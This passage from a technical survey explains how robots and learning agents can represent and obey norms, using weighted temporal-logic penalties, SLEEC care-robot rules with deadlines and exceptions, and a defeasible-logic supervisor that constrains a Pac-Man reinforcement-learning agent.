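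If γ were 0.999, permanent neglect would carry a penalty of 1,000. In the phone scenario, the robot would then accept a penalty of 200 for vacuuming the glass rather than disturb the caller. Its choice switches when γ is just below 0.995. Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced the discount factor to keep the sums finite, but changing it by 0.005 is enough to change whether the robot interrupts a phone call.

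Discounting also puts a ceiling on what each norm can ever cost:

| Norm | Violation for one step, now | Violation at every step, for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 1 | 100 |
| Interrupting | 5 | 500 |
| Damage | 200 | 20,000 |
| Injury | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |

With this discount factor, a certain, immediate injury carries a larger penalty than violating the other three norms forever, whose penalties total 20,600. No amount of dirt can therefore justify an immediate injury, even though the weights look like rates at which any norm could be traded for any other.

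Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that discounting future wrongs is debatable. They mention two alternatives, planning for a fixed number of steps and minimizing the average penalty per step. Planning for a fixed number of steps would be similarly short-sighted. Averaging is worse, because over endless time the effect of any temporary violation shrinks to nothing, so the robot would be indifferent to injuring someone once.

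### How the model grows

The extra choices make the model much larger. Each ordinary action now comes in one version for every combination of kept and suspended norms, so n norms multiply the number of actions by 2ⁿ. With four norms, "vacuum" becomes 16 different actions. The number of states is multiplied by the product of the sizes of all the automata. If each automaton has only two states, the growth is:

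| Norms | Versions of each action | Copies of each state | Growth in state-action pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 256 times |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | about 1 million times |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion times |

With three states per automaton, 20 norms would produce about 3.5 billion copies of each state. A planner can leave out the combinations that the robot can't reach. But a single complicated norm can also need a large automaton. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan note in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* that for a version of LTL with finite time, the translation from formula to automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, although it stays manageable for most norms.

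Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that their method becomes intractable for even moderately large sets of norms, and suggest first working out which norms are likely to be relevant. That would bring back norm activation as a separate step. Selecting 10 norms out of 20 would reduce the growth from a factor of about a trillion to a factor of about a million.

A later planner from the same laboratory, described in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020), removes part of the problem. It drops the choice between keeping and suspending a norm, so the number of actions no longer grows, but the number of states still does. It also doesn't discount violations, and it records only whether the robot has violated a norm, not for how long. This would suit a rule against theft but not the cleaning norm, which the first mess would violate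 permanently. After that, the norm would give the robot no reason to clean.

### "Shall" and "will"

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, questions whether LTL is suitable for norms at all. People can violate an obligation without any inconsistency, which makes obligations different from other constraints. They can also make up for some violations afterwards. His example is a fictional privacy act:

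- Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it makes up for collecting it.
- Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Let C stand for a court order, A for collecting personal information, B for destroying it and D for collecting medical information. Governatori translates "forbidden" as "never" (G¬) and "permitted" as "eventually" (◇). The permission that comes with a court order becomes C → ◇A, and the ban on collecting medical information becomes G¬A → G¬D. Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds of information and then destroys the personal information. Since A has happened, G¬A is false, and the second formula no longer rules out D. The company therefore satisfies every formula in the translation. But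 Governatori consulted about a dozen legal professionals, and they all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, blame the translation, because "permitted" doesn't mean "will eventually happen". They use LTL to describe which courses of events violate the act:

◇(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬◇B)))

The formula is true if, at some point, there is no court order and someone either collects medical information or collects personal information and never destroys it. The company's conduct fits this description, so the formula gives the correct result.

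Governatori had already conceded that his example shows only that one translation fails. But he considers formulas worked out from the verdicts useless, because people must first do the legal reasoning. This criticism is partly right. To write the formula above, someone had to infer from the act that a court order also makes it legal to collect medical information, and a robot given only the formula can't make such inferences.

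The objection is less serious for the cleaning robot, because its formulas describe conduct and the penalty for violating them expresses the "shall." "The rooms are always clean" is false in the simulated home, but the robot carries on without contradiction. However, it cannot derive further norms from those it has. Kasenberg accepts that LTL is insufficient for complex reasoning about duties, and suggests combining it with deontic operators.

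### Permissions and duties after a violation

Neufeld and colleagues point out that Kasenberg and Scheutz mention neither permissions nor contrary-to-duty obligations. A designer could add a contrary-to-duty obligation fairly easily, for example with the norm G(robotDamaged → ◇reported), which means that the robot must report any damage, and a weight of 10. A damaged robot would already have incurred the penalty for the damage but could still avoid the extra 10 by reporting it. The two norms can't contradict each other as Chisholm's rules did, because their penalties are added together. The formula does not record that the duty to report exists because of a violation, but the robot doesn't need that information to act correctly.

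Permissions are harder to represent because nobody can violate a permission, so it has no violation cost. The designer can write each permission into a prohibition as an exception, for example by limiting the norm against interrupting to times when there is no emergency, but must then rewrite an existing formula for every new permission.

Neufeld and colleagues keep the exception separate. They describe the violation of each norm in LTL and attach a punishment to it, so that a simulated merchant learns to comply by trial and error. In one test, the merchant may not take wood from trees, and each violation brings a punishment of 88.1. They write the permission to take wood when the merchant has none as a formula with a reward of 88.1, which cancels the punishment. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second after the permission took effect, and then obeyed the ban again.

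### Where the weights come from

Kasenberg and Scheutz do not derive the numbers 1, 5, 200 and 40,000, and some of the robot's decisions depend on them. If the weight for damage were 100 instead of 200, the robot in the phone scenario would vacuum the glass and let the person talk.

One way to set the weights is to learn them from people. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz present an algorithm that takes a set of norms and observations of an agent's behavior, and computes the weights that best explain the behavior. This replaces guesses with evidence about what people do, so if cleaners routinely take risks that nobody would defend, the robot will learn a low weight for safety. The observations also have to include cases where the norms conflict, because otherwise any weights would explain them equally well.

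A designer could instead rank the norms. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, give each norm a priority as well as a weight. The robot trades norms of equal priority according to their weights, but never violates a norm to satisfy others of lower priority, however many there are. In their example, a robot must bring home everything its owner wants from a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch, but can afford only one of them. A rule with higher priority forbids it to leave with anything it hasn't bought:

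⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

The brackets around o mean that each stolen object counts as a separate violation. The robot buys the glasses. When someone asks why it did not leave with everything, it compares its plan with the best alternative and answers that the alternative "would have broken more important rules". A ranking is easier to explain this way than a sum of weights. People who read such dialogues found them more intelligible than two simpler versions, although all three used the same reasoning and differed mainly in wording.

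Neufeld and colleagues start from a ranking of norms and compute the smallest punishments that enforce it. Their merchant's most important norm is to reach the market before sunset, and the next is to stay out of dangerous areas. Computing the punishments for these two norms took about two and a half hours and gave 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important norm has the smaller punishment, presumably because the merchant also earns rewards for selling goods at the market. A weight computed this way therefore does not directly measure a norm's strength.

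The effect of a penalty also depends on what the robot gains from the violation. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros, Governatori and colleagues (2026) chose a deontic logic over LTL for a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid with one forbidden cell. One version of the robot still penalizes each violation, by the equivalent of 6.7 centimeters of progress toward the goal. It reached the goal in about 96% of runs but kept the whole cube out of the forbidden cell in only 45%. Another version, which discarded any action it predicted to be illegal, reached the goal in 66% of runs and avoided the cell in about 65%.

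*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes a drawback of strict rankings. Where there is always some risk of violating the most important norm, an agent may ignore its task and all its other norms to reduce that risk slightly. If every trip across the floor had a tiny chance of injuring someone, a cleaning robot with an absolute priority on safety would never leave its dock. With the weights of Kasenberg and Scheutz, never cleaning carries a penalty of 100, so the robot would go out as long as the risk of an immediate injury was below 1 in 400.

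## A care robot's rules with deadlines and exceptions

Care work often involves deadlines and exceptions, which are hard to express in the cleaning robot's temporal logic. Its operator "eventually" sets no time limit, and a designer who wants to add an exception has to rewrite the norm. The SLEEC approach, named for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules, supports both. Lawyers, ethicists, carers and engineers agree on rules in something close to ordinary English, and software translates the rules into logic and checks them for mistakes.

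Beverley Townsend and colleagues, who introduced the approach in 2022, gave the example of a nursing-home robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless the user is undressed. In that case it should keep them closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, when it should open them.

### What "unless" means

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) argue that "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" is a weaker claim than "the robot opens the curtains if, and only if, the user is dressed". They use a test from the philosopher Paul Grice, by which a suggestion is not part of a sentence's meaning if the speaker can withdraw it without contradiction. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she misses it when she is in Rome, but the speaker can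 add that she may then join remotely. The clause about distress withdraws a suggestion in the same way.

They therefore define "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ. The words "in which case χ" add a further condition, ψ → χ. A rule with a trigger C₀, a normal duty O₀ and two nested exceptions becomes three implications:

- C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ → O₂

For the curtains, let a mean that the user asks, d that the user is dressed and h that the user is highly distressed. Let o be the obligation to open the curtains, n the obligation not to open them and s the obligation to say why. The rule is then

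(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

If the user has asked, the robot reaches these conclusions:

| User | Not highly distressed | Highly distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed | Open the curtains | Open the curtains |
| Undressed | Keep them closed and explain | Open the curtains |

If nobody has asked, the rule creates no obligation.

Troquard and colleagues also write the rule in answer set programming, a language in which a solver computes which facts follow from a list of rules. With longer names than theirs, the program is:

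```
open(Y)        :- asks(X,Y), dressed(X).
open(Y)        :- asks(X,Y), not dressed(X), distressed(X).
keep_closed(Y) :- asks(X,Y), not dressed(X), not distressed(X).
explain(X,Y)   :- asks(X,Y), not dressed(X), not distressed(X).
```

The sign ":-" means "if". The solver returned the obligation to open the curtains when it was given the facts that a user had asked and was highly distressed, but not the fact that the user was dressed.

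Here "not dressed(X)" means that the program cannot show that X is dressed, which matters when the robot's sensors fail. In classical logic, a robot that has detected only the user's request can't determine which duty it has. The program instead treats the user as undressed and calm, so the robot keeps the curtains closed. This default protects privacy, but it also makes the robot refuse a distressed user if it fails to detect the distress.

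Because o and n are separate symbols, a second rule could require the robot to keep the curtains closed at night without producing a contradiction. The robot would then have both obligations without normative explosion, but it would not detect the conflict unless someone added the formula ¬(o ∧ n).

Deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the set. In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) expect a robot to have tens of rules, not hundreds, so this may matter little in practice.

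Researchers also disagree about nested exceptions, which is a more practical problem. In Troquard and colleagues' translation above, distress counts only if the user is undressed. In the rule language of Getir Yaman and colleagues, the last exception whose condition is true takes effect, even if the earlier ones are false. Both readings give the same result for the curtains rule, because a dressed user gets open curtains either way. They give different results for Getir Yaman and colleagues' firefighting drone rule. When an operator starts the camera, the drone must sound an alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home, unless the temperature is above 35°C, in which case it has no duty. If it is 40°C and nobody is nearby, the drone has no duty in Getir Yaman and colleagues' language, but must sound the alarm under Troquard and colleagues' translation. De Sanctis, Filippone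 and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, borrow the drone rule but use Troquard and colleagues' translation, so their drone would have to sound the alarm.

### Deadlines and durations

The rule language of Getir Yaman and colleagues has events, which happen at an instant, and measures, which are values the robot can read at any time. A request to open the curtains is an event, and whether the user is dressed is a measure. Some measures need a good deal of interpretation, such as distress, which a robot might judge by combining heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. A rule has the form "when event and condition then response", and the rule's writer can add "within" for a time limit, "unless" for an exception and "otherwise" for a fallback.

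Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, give the robot 30 minutes to open the curtains, with the exception for undressed users. Metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators of linear temporal logic, can express such a rule. "Whenever a, then b within d" becomes

G(a → ◇[0,d] b)

where ◇[0,d] means "at some time between now and d from now". For the curtains, a is a request from a dressed user, b is the opening of the curtains and d is 30 minutes. Feng and colleagues express the same condition in first-order logic: for every request at time t from a dressed user, the robot opens the curtains at some time t′ such that t ≤ t′ ≤ t + 30.

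*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) uses another format, a triple ⟨Pre, Post, τ⟩, for the obligations of agents in a simulated game. The precondition triggers the obligation, the postcondition discharges it, and τ is the time allowed. For example, a cleaner agent that finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps. The curtains rule would be ⟨request from a dressed user, curtains open, 30 minutes⟩. The triple has no place for a fallback, and a designer must write any exception into the precondition. The agents also handle obligations in the order they arise, so an urgent one may wait behind one with plenty of time left.

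These are obligations to achieve something, and a single act discharges them. An obligation to maintain something lasts for a whole period, such as staying with a person for 30 minutes after a fall. In metric temporal logic the inner operator changes from "at some time" to "at all times":

G(a → G[0,d] b)

Responses in the SLEEC language are momentary events, so an author has to express this as a ban on the event that would end the state: "not LeaveUser within 30 minutes", where "within" means "at any time during". The robot violates this ban as soon as it leaves, but its compliance is certain only once the 30 minutes are over. By contrast, the robot complies with the curtain rule as soon as it opens the curtains, and it cannot violate that rule before the deadline.

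The robot checks exceptions only when the rule is triggered. If a dressed user asks for the curtains and undresses ten minutes later, the robot can open them after 20 minutes and still comply with the rule. Preventing this would require another rule that takes effect when the user undresses.

### When the time runs out

A rule with a time limit should also determine what happens when the time is up. Getir Yaman and colleagues define this with tock-CSP, a notation for interacting processes in which a special event, *tock*, marks the passing of one unit of time. Each rule becomes a process that waits for its trigger, monitors the response and then waits for the next trigger. Four of the drone's rules, which concern filming near a person and flying home after an alarm, give different results:

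| Response | What happens with time |
|---|---|
| Sound the alarm | The duty persists until the drone sounds the alarm |
| Sound the alarm within 2 seconds | After 2 seconds of silence, the drone has violated the rule and has no further instruction |
| Sound the alarm within 2 seconds, otherwise go home | After 2 seconds of silence, a duty to go home replaces the duty to sound the alarm |
| Do not go home within 5 minutes | The ban lapses after 5 minutes |

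The right choice depends on the purpose of the rule. A warning about filming loses much of its value once the drone has filmed the person. An emergency call is still worth making after its deadline, so the rule's author should add "otherwise" and require the call again. This fallback is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and it causes no contradiction because it takes effect only after the original duty has ended. Feng and colleagues count a rule as fulfilled if the robot carries out the fallback, so a log that recorded only whether the drone had fulfilled its rules would not show that it had failed to warn anyone. The cleaning robot, by contrast, incurs a penalty for the original violation whatever it does afterwards.

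When a response has no time limit, Getir Yaman and colleagues let the robot carry it out at any later time, while Feng and colleagues require it to do so immediately.

### A fire and a fall

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe the rules of ALMI, a prototype that uses a wheeled robot with an arm. It helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help in an emergency. With the names shortened, two of its rules are:

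- Fire rule: when SmokeAlarm then CallHelp within 2 minutes
- Fall rule: when PersonOnFloor then CallHelp within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, then not CallHelp within 4 minutes

Each rule is reasonable, and the robot can often obey both. Suppose the person falls at minute 0 and refuses help, so the ban on calling lasts until minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot has until minute 5 to call and can do so once the ban ends. If the alarm sounds at minute 1, the robot must call by minute 3, before the ban ends. The rules conflict whenever the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall.

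Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. When the fall comes first, the robot then always has time to call after the ban, though it may have to wait up to a minute while the kitchen burns. The rules can still conflict when the smoke alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0, and the robot has not yet called when the person falls at minute 1.5 and refuses help. The ban now lasts until minute 2.5, but the robot must call about the fire by minute 2. The robot could avoid the conflict by calling as soon as the alarm sounds, but the fire rule doesn't require this. Adding an exception for smoke to the fall rule would fix this case. The shorter ban would still be needed when the fall comes first, because there is no smoke yet when the robot checks the exceptions.

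### Searching for faults

People are bad at spotting such conflicts in a list of 30 rules, so the SLEEC researchers automated the search. Getir Yaman and colleagues use a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. It runs the processes for two rules together and looks for a state where the rules block all further progress. For example, one rule requires a drone to fly home within a minute if its battery is critical and the air is below 25°C, and another forbids it to fly home for five minutes after sounding an alarm. The checker found a case in which the battery becomes critical and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, so the one-minute deadline arrives while the drone is still forbidden to fly home.

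This method compares rules in pairs, so it can miss a conflict that arises only when three rules are combined. It can also report conflicts that someone reading the rules in English wouldn't see. If one rule requires the drone to go home and another requires it to sound the alarm, the drone could presumably do both. But in tock-CSP, a rule can block the other responses it mentions until the drone has carried out the one it requires, and in one of the paper's examples, two such rules block each other.

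Feng and colleagues examine the whole set at once. Their tool turns each question about the rules into a search for a course of events. To test whether a rule is redundant, it looks for a course of events that obeys all the other rules and violates this one. If there is none, the rule adds nothing. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, list five faults that the tool can detect:

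| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| A rule conflicts with others whenever it applies | After a request, the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes and must not open them for 40 |
| A rule conflicts with others in some situations | The fire rule and the fall rule |
| A rule is redundant | The robot must signal immediately after a request and open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal, so a 30-minute limit adds nothing |
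| The rules are too restrictive | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, so it can't stay for 30 |
| The rules are insufficient | The robot may open the curtains on a user who has undressed since asking |

Several of these faults depend on the numbers. If the robot had 40 minutes after the signal, the 30-minute limit would no longer be redundant. The tools can also identify different rules as redundant. Given "sound the alarm" and "sound the alarm within 2 seconds", the checker of Getir Yaman and colleagues reports the rule without a time limit as redundant. Under the definitions of Feng and colleagues, that rule requires an immediate alarm, so the two-second rule is redundant. The tool of Feng and colleagues also leaves out some conflicts that arise only indirectly, so a set of rules may still contain situational conflicts when the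 tool reports none.

### Nine case studies

Feng and colleagues tested their tool on nine systems, including a robot that helps people dress, a drone that treats diseased trees, a system that monitors drivers, and ALMI. Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules. ALMI had 39 rules with 8 exceptions, and the dressing robot had 31 rules with 39 exceptions. The tool took less than 50 seconds for each system.

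The analysis found no rules that conflicted whenever they applied, probably because their writers had already reviewed them by hand. It did find 20 conflicts limited to particular situations, 8 redundant rules, 2 cases of excessive restriction and 38 of insufficiency. The total is 68 faults, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The rule writers rejected another six reports of insufficiency as false alarms. Each conflict depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 measures in its system, which helps explain why the manual review missed them.

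The results show that careful people write rules with faults that software can find quickly. No robot acted on the corrected rules in the study, so the results don't show that those rules make a robot behave well. The people who wrote the rules and judged the tool's reports were co-authors of the paper, but they didn't build the tool.

### Tools from 2025 and 2026

Kolyakov and colleagues revised the tool after users complained that its reports listed every measure at every moment. The new reports show only the measures that matter to a conflict. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor tested the new version. All four resolved faults faster than with the old one, and the average time for a conflict fell by about two fifths. This is weak evidence that the new reports helped, because only four people took part and the editor now also completed rules automatically. The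 University of Toronto's *Real-world Use Cases Normative Requirements Repository* contains the rules and the corrections their writers made. To resolve one of ALMI's conflicts, for example, they added an event in which the robot asks about calling for help.

Other software checks a robot's design against the rules. Calinescu and colleagues describe a version of ALMI that finishes its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker produced a sequence in which the robot was fetching ingredients when the person fell, and called for help only after five minutes, one minute too late. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) explains the whole process, from collecting rules to checking a design, with the example of a robot that helps people dress.

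Even a correctly designed robot can encounter conditions that its design model left out, so De Sanctis and colleagues enforce the rules while the robot is running. A separate program monitors the robot, determines its current obligations and steers its behavior. Designers can add or remove rules without rebuilding the rest of the software. This separation suits SLEEC rules because, as *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes, they govern how the system responds to particular conditions without changing its overall goals.

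In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose writing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, which would allow "highly distressed" to be true to a degree. In the curtains rule, that condition is either true or false, so the robot's duty changes abruptly at some threshold.

### Exceptions nobody foresaw

The most serious objection to the approach is that people must think of every exception in advance. The original fall rule forbids the robot to call for help when the person does not assent. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would never call help for the person who most needs it. Calinescu and colleagues correct this by applying the ban only if the person is responsive. The robot must then also be able to ask whether the person is all right and recognize whether they answer.

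Automatic checking could expose this fault because it compares the rules with purposes and dangers that people have listed, and helping an unresponsive person was one of ALMI's purposes. It can't discover a danger that nobody has listed, or an exception that depends on a measure nobody has defined. In the nine case studies, about 60% of the authors' corrections added a rule, so even experts who had reviewed their work had left out a lot.

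Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and cite Alan Turing, who thought it impossible to write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. They want a way to decide when a set of rules is sufficient, and would cancel a robot whose designers can't reach that point. A robot with a few fixed tasks faces fewer circumstances than a person, so its list of exceptions is more manageable. But a private home is not a controlled setting, and even the corrected fall rule has a gap. Suppose a person falls, tells the robot not to call anyone and loses consciousness half a minute later. The robot checked for responsiveness when the person fell, so the ban on calling applies. The ban lapses after a minute, but the exception has already replaced the duty to call, and the robot won't have that duty again unless it detects a new fall.

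## Learning agents supervised by defeasible rules

The care robot's exceptions are written into the rule they modify, so adding one means rewriting the rule. With defeasible rules, a designer can add an exception as a separate rule that defeats the original. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) uses such rules to control an agent that has learned its behavior by trial and error. If norms are trained into such an agent through rewards, designers must retrain it whenever a norm changes, and nobody can read the norms in the trained agent. The paper instead keeps the norms in a rule base, which a program called the normative supervisor checks before each action.

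### Pac-Man and the supervisor

The agent plays the arcade game Pac-Man in a maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts that wander at random. It earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses a point at every step. The game normally ends if a ghost touches Pac-Man, but after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The agent learns to estimate the future score from each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate.

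The only norm in the basic version is that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, which Neufeld and colleagues call "vegan". Eating is not one of the agent's actions, which are North, South, East, West and Stop, so the rule base has to link the norm to movements. Suppose Pac-Man is at position (2,3) and a scared ghost is at (2,5). The supervisor turns this state into three facts: pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) and scared. The reasoning then has three steps:

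1. pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) → inNorthRange. The ghost could reach the cell north of Pac-Man in one move.
2. ⇒O ¬eat. This is the vegan norm, which has no conditions and always applies.
3. scared, inNorthRange, O(¬eat) ⇒O ¬North. Moving north could amount to eating the ghost, so it is forbidden.

The theorem prover SPINdle derives O(¬North), an obligation not to move North. The supervisor then removes North from the list of possible actions, and the agent takes whichever remaining action it expects to score best. The rules treat any move that might lead to eating a ghost as if it certainly would.

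Sometimes every action is forbidden. The supervisor then tests each action by adding the assumption that it is obligatory, and computes a score:

score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

It returns the action with the highest score as the "lesser evil" and breaks any tie using the agent's own estimates. The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who held that one should prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

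### How the logic reaches a conclusion

The rule base uses defeasible deontic logic, which Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) explain more fully in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*. A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation. There are three kinds of rule:

- A strict rule, a → b, has no exceptions. A robot in the kitchen is in the house.
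- A defeasible rule, a ⇒ b, holds unless something defeats it. Written ⇒O, it produces an obligation.
- A defeater, a ⇝ b, cannot establish b. It can only prevent a defeasible rule from establishing ¬b.

The superiority relation r > s means that rule r overrides rule s when both apply and their conclusions contradict each other. To prove O(p), the prover must find a rule for p whose conditions are true. It must also check that every rule for ¬p fails, either because its conditions are false or because a stronger rule for p defeats it.

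If two defeasible rules of equal rank lead to opposite conclusions, neither conclusion can be proved. The conflict therefore can't cause a normative explosion, as it did in the hospital robot with two codes. The reasoning is also efficient, since its running time grows only linearly with the size of the theory.

The logic distinguishes weak from strong permission. An action is weakly permitted if the prover cannot derive a prohibition, which may only mean that nobody has written one. It is strongly permitted if a rule explicitly makes an exception. Defeaters are well suited to such exceptions because they can, for example, lift a ban on entering a room without obliging the robot to enter.

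Some versions also have chains of compensatory obligations, written b₁ ⊗ b₂. The robot must do b₁, and if the facts show that it has failed, it must do b₂. The ⊗ operator expresses a contrary-to-duty obligation within a single rule. It avoids the contradiction in Chisholm's puzzle because the second duty arises only after the robot has violated the first.

### A cube in a forbidden cell

Waldner and colleagues use this logic for their simulated robot arm, which pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The center, cell 4, is off limits unless a sign is green. Two of their rules, with labels added here, are enough for a worked example:

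- ban: cube ⇒O ¬in_cell(4) ⊗ exit_cell(4)
- pass: sign(green) ⇒P in_cell(4)
- superiority: pass > ban

The condition "cube" is true whenever there is a cube. Suppose the sign is yellow and the cube has slipped into the center. The facts are cube, sign(yellow) and in_cell(4), and the reasoning is as follows:

1. The condition of *ban* is true, which supports O(¬in_cell(4)).
2. The only opposing rule is *pass*, whose condition is false because the sign isn't green.
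3. O(¬in_cell(4)) therefore holds.
4. The fact in_cell(4) violates this obligation, so the chain moves to its second part.
5. Nothing opposes leaving the cell, so O(exit_cell(4)) holds.

The robot must now push the cube out. If the sign turns green first, both rules apply and *pass* takes priority. The cube is then permitted to be in the center, so there is no violation and no duty to push it out.

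Waldner and colleagues also deliberately use an unresolved conflict between two rules to make the robot stop. When the sign is red, one rule requires the cube to be in the center and another requires it to stay out, and neither rule takes priority. The reasoner treats both options as permitted, and a further rule turns that pair of permissions into an obligation not to move.

### What the supervisor achieved

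The 2022 paper tested the supervisor in batches of 1,000 games. These results are for an agent that had learned to hunt scared ghosts:

| Norms in force | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Don't eat ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Don't eat the blue ghost | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Don't eat ghosts or enter power-pellet cells | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |

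Under the vegan norm, the agent ate about 98% fewer ghosts and did not lose more games. The theory rarely had more than 50 rules, partly because the supervisor generates position rules only for the current state. SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to compute its conclusions.

The agent still ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 vegan games. Neufeld and colleagues prove that it has no compliant action in only two kinds of position: a passage with a scared ghost on each side, and a dead end with a scared ghost at the entrance. The records also showed a fault in the facts the supervisor used. In a vegetarian game, where only the blue ghost was off limits, Pac-Man and that ghost reached a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost became scared after the supervisor had approved the move, so no rule had applied.

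The last row of the table shows a drawback of separating norms from learning. The agent can win without power pellets, but its estimates don't account for the ban, so it keeps ranking the blocked move highest. Its second choice may be to stand still, in some cases until a ghost catches it. The supervisor also checks only one move ahead, so it can't keep the agent out of a trap unless someone adds a rule that forbids approaching it.

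Neufeld and colleagues also tested explicit permissions. In one version, once Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, a defeater permits it to eat any others. The agent violated the norm 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. They suspect that the points earned under the permission taught the agent to enter positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable. The permission does create that incentive, but the evidence that the agent learned from it is weak, since a rise from at most 43 violations to 55 could easily be chance.

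Another version adds a contrary-to-duty obligation requiring Pac-Man to stand still if it eats a ghost. In a recorded position where every action broke the vegan norm, the supervisor now recommended only Stop, because moving would have broken both rules.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes another supervisor for the same game, built with a different reasoner, DLV. Its rules also forbid Pac-Man from stopping where a scared ghost could move into him.

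### Bringing norms into training

One remedy for the agent's poor second choices is to let it learn about the norms. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the supervisor during training as well as during play. Its agent has an abstract duty to be benevolent, and further rules define what counts as eating and classify eating a person as not benevolent. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) adds violation counting, a technique that lets this kind of training handle more sets of norms.

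Restraining bolts, named after the devices that keep droids obedient in *Star Wars*, don't use the theorem prover. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, use them to penalize an agent for violations, which they specify in temporal logic. They don't reward compliance, because an agent could then prolong its task to collect more rewards.

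In the 2025 version, Neufeld and colleagues train a simulated merchant with punishments computed from a ranking of norms. When the only norm was to avoid dangerous areas, the merchant circled near home until time ran out, because every route to the market crossed one. When a higher-ranked norm required it to reach the market before sunset, it crossed the first dangerous area but avoided a second, even though the route through the second offered more goods. In another test, the merchant learned to follow a contrary-to-duty norm that required it to hand over its goods if bandits attacked it in a dangerous area.

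The agent learns a separate estimate for each norm, so a designer can suspend a norm without retraining the agent, although the punishments may need recomputing. The approach guarantees that the best policy minimizes violations in order of priority. However, it is less convenient than a rule base because the designer has to work out what counts as a violation or an exception before training.

Benoît Alcaraz's thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (March 2026), restores more of the reasoning. Its agent has several advisors, which represent parties such as the user, the police and the manufacturer. They exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the present state. One argument can defeat a norm, and another can defeat that argument and so reinstate the norm. The agent trains on the outcome of the exchange as well as the task reward. Another program extracts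 exceptions to known norms from records of behavior, so that experts don't have to write them all.

Alcaraz tested the agent on a simulated taxi, with norms such as a ban on speeding, and separately tested the extraction program on standard classification datasets. The tests therefore don't show that exceptions extracted from data would lead to good driving.

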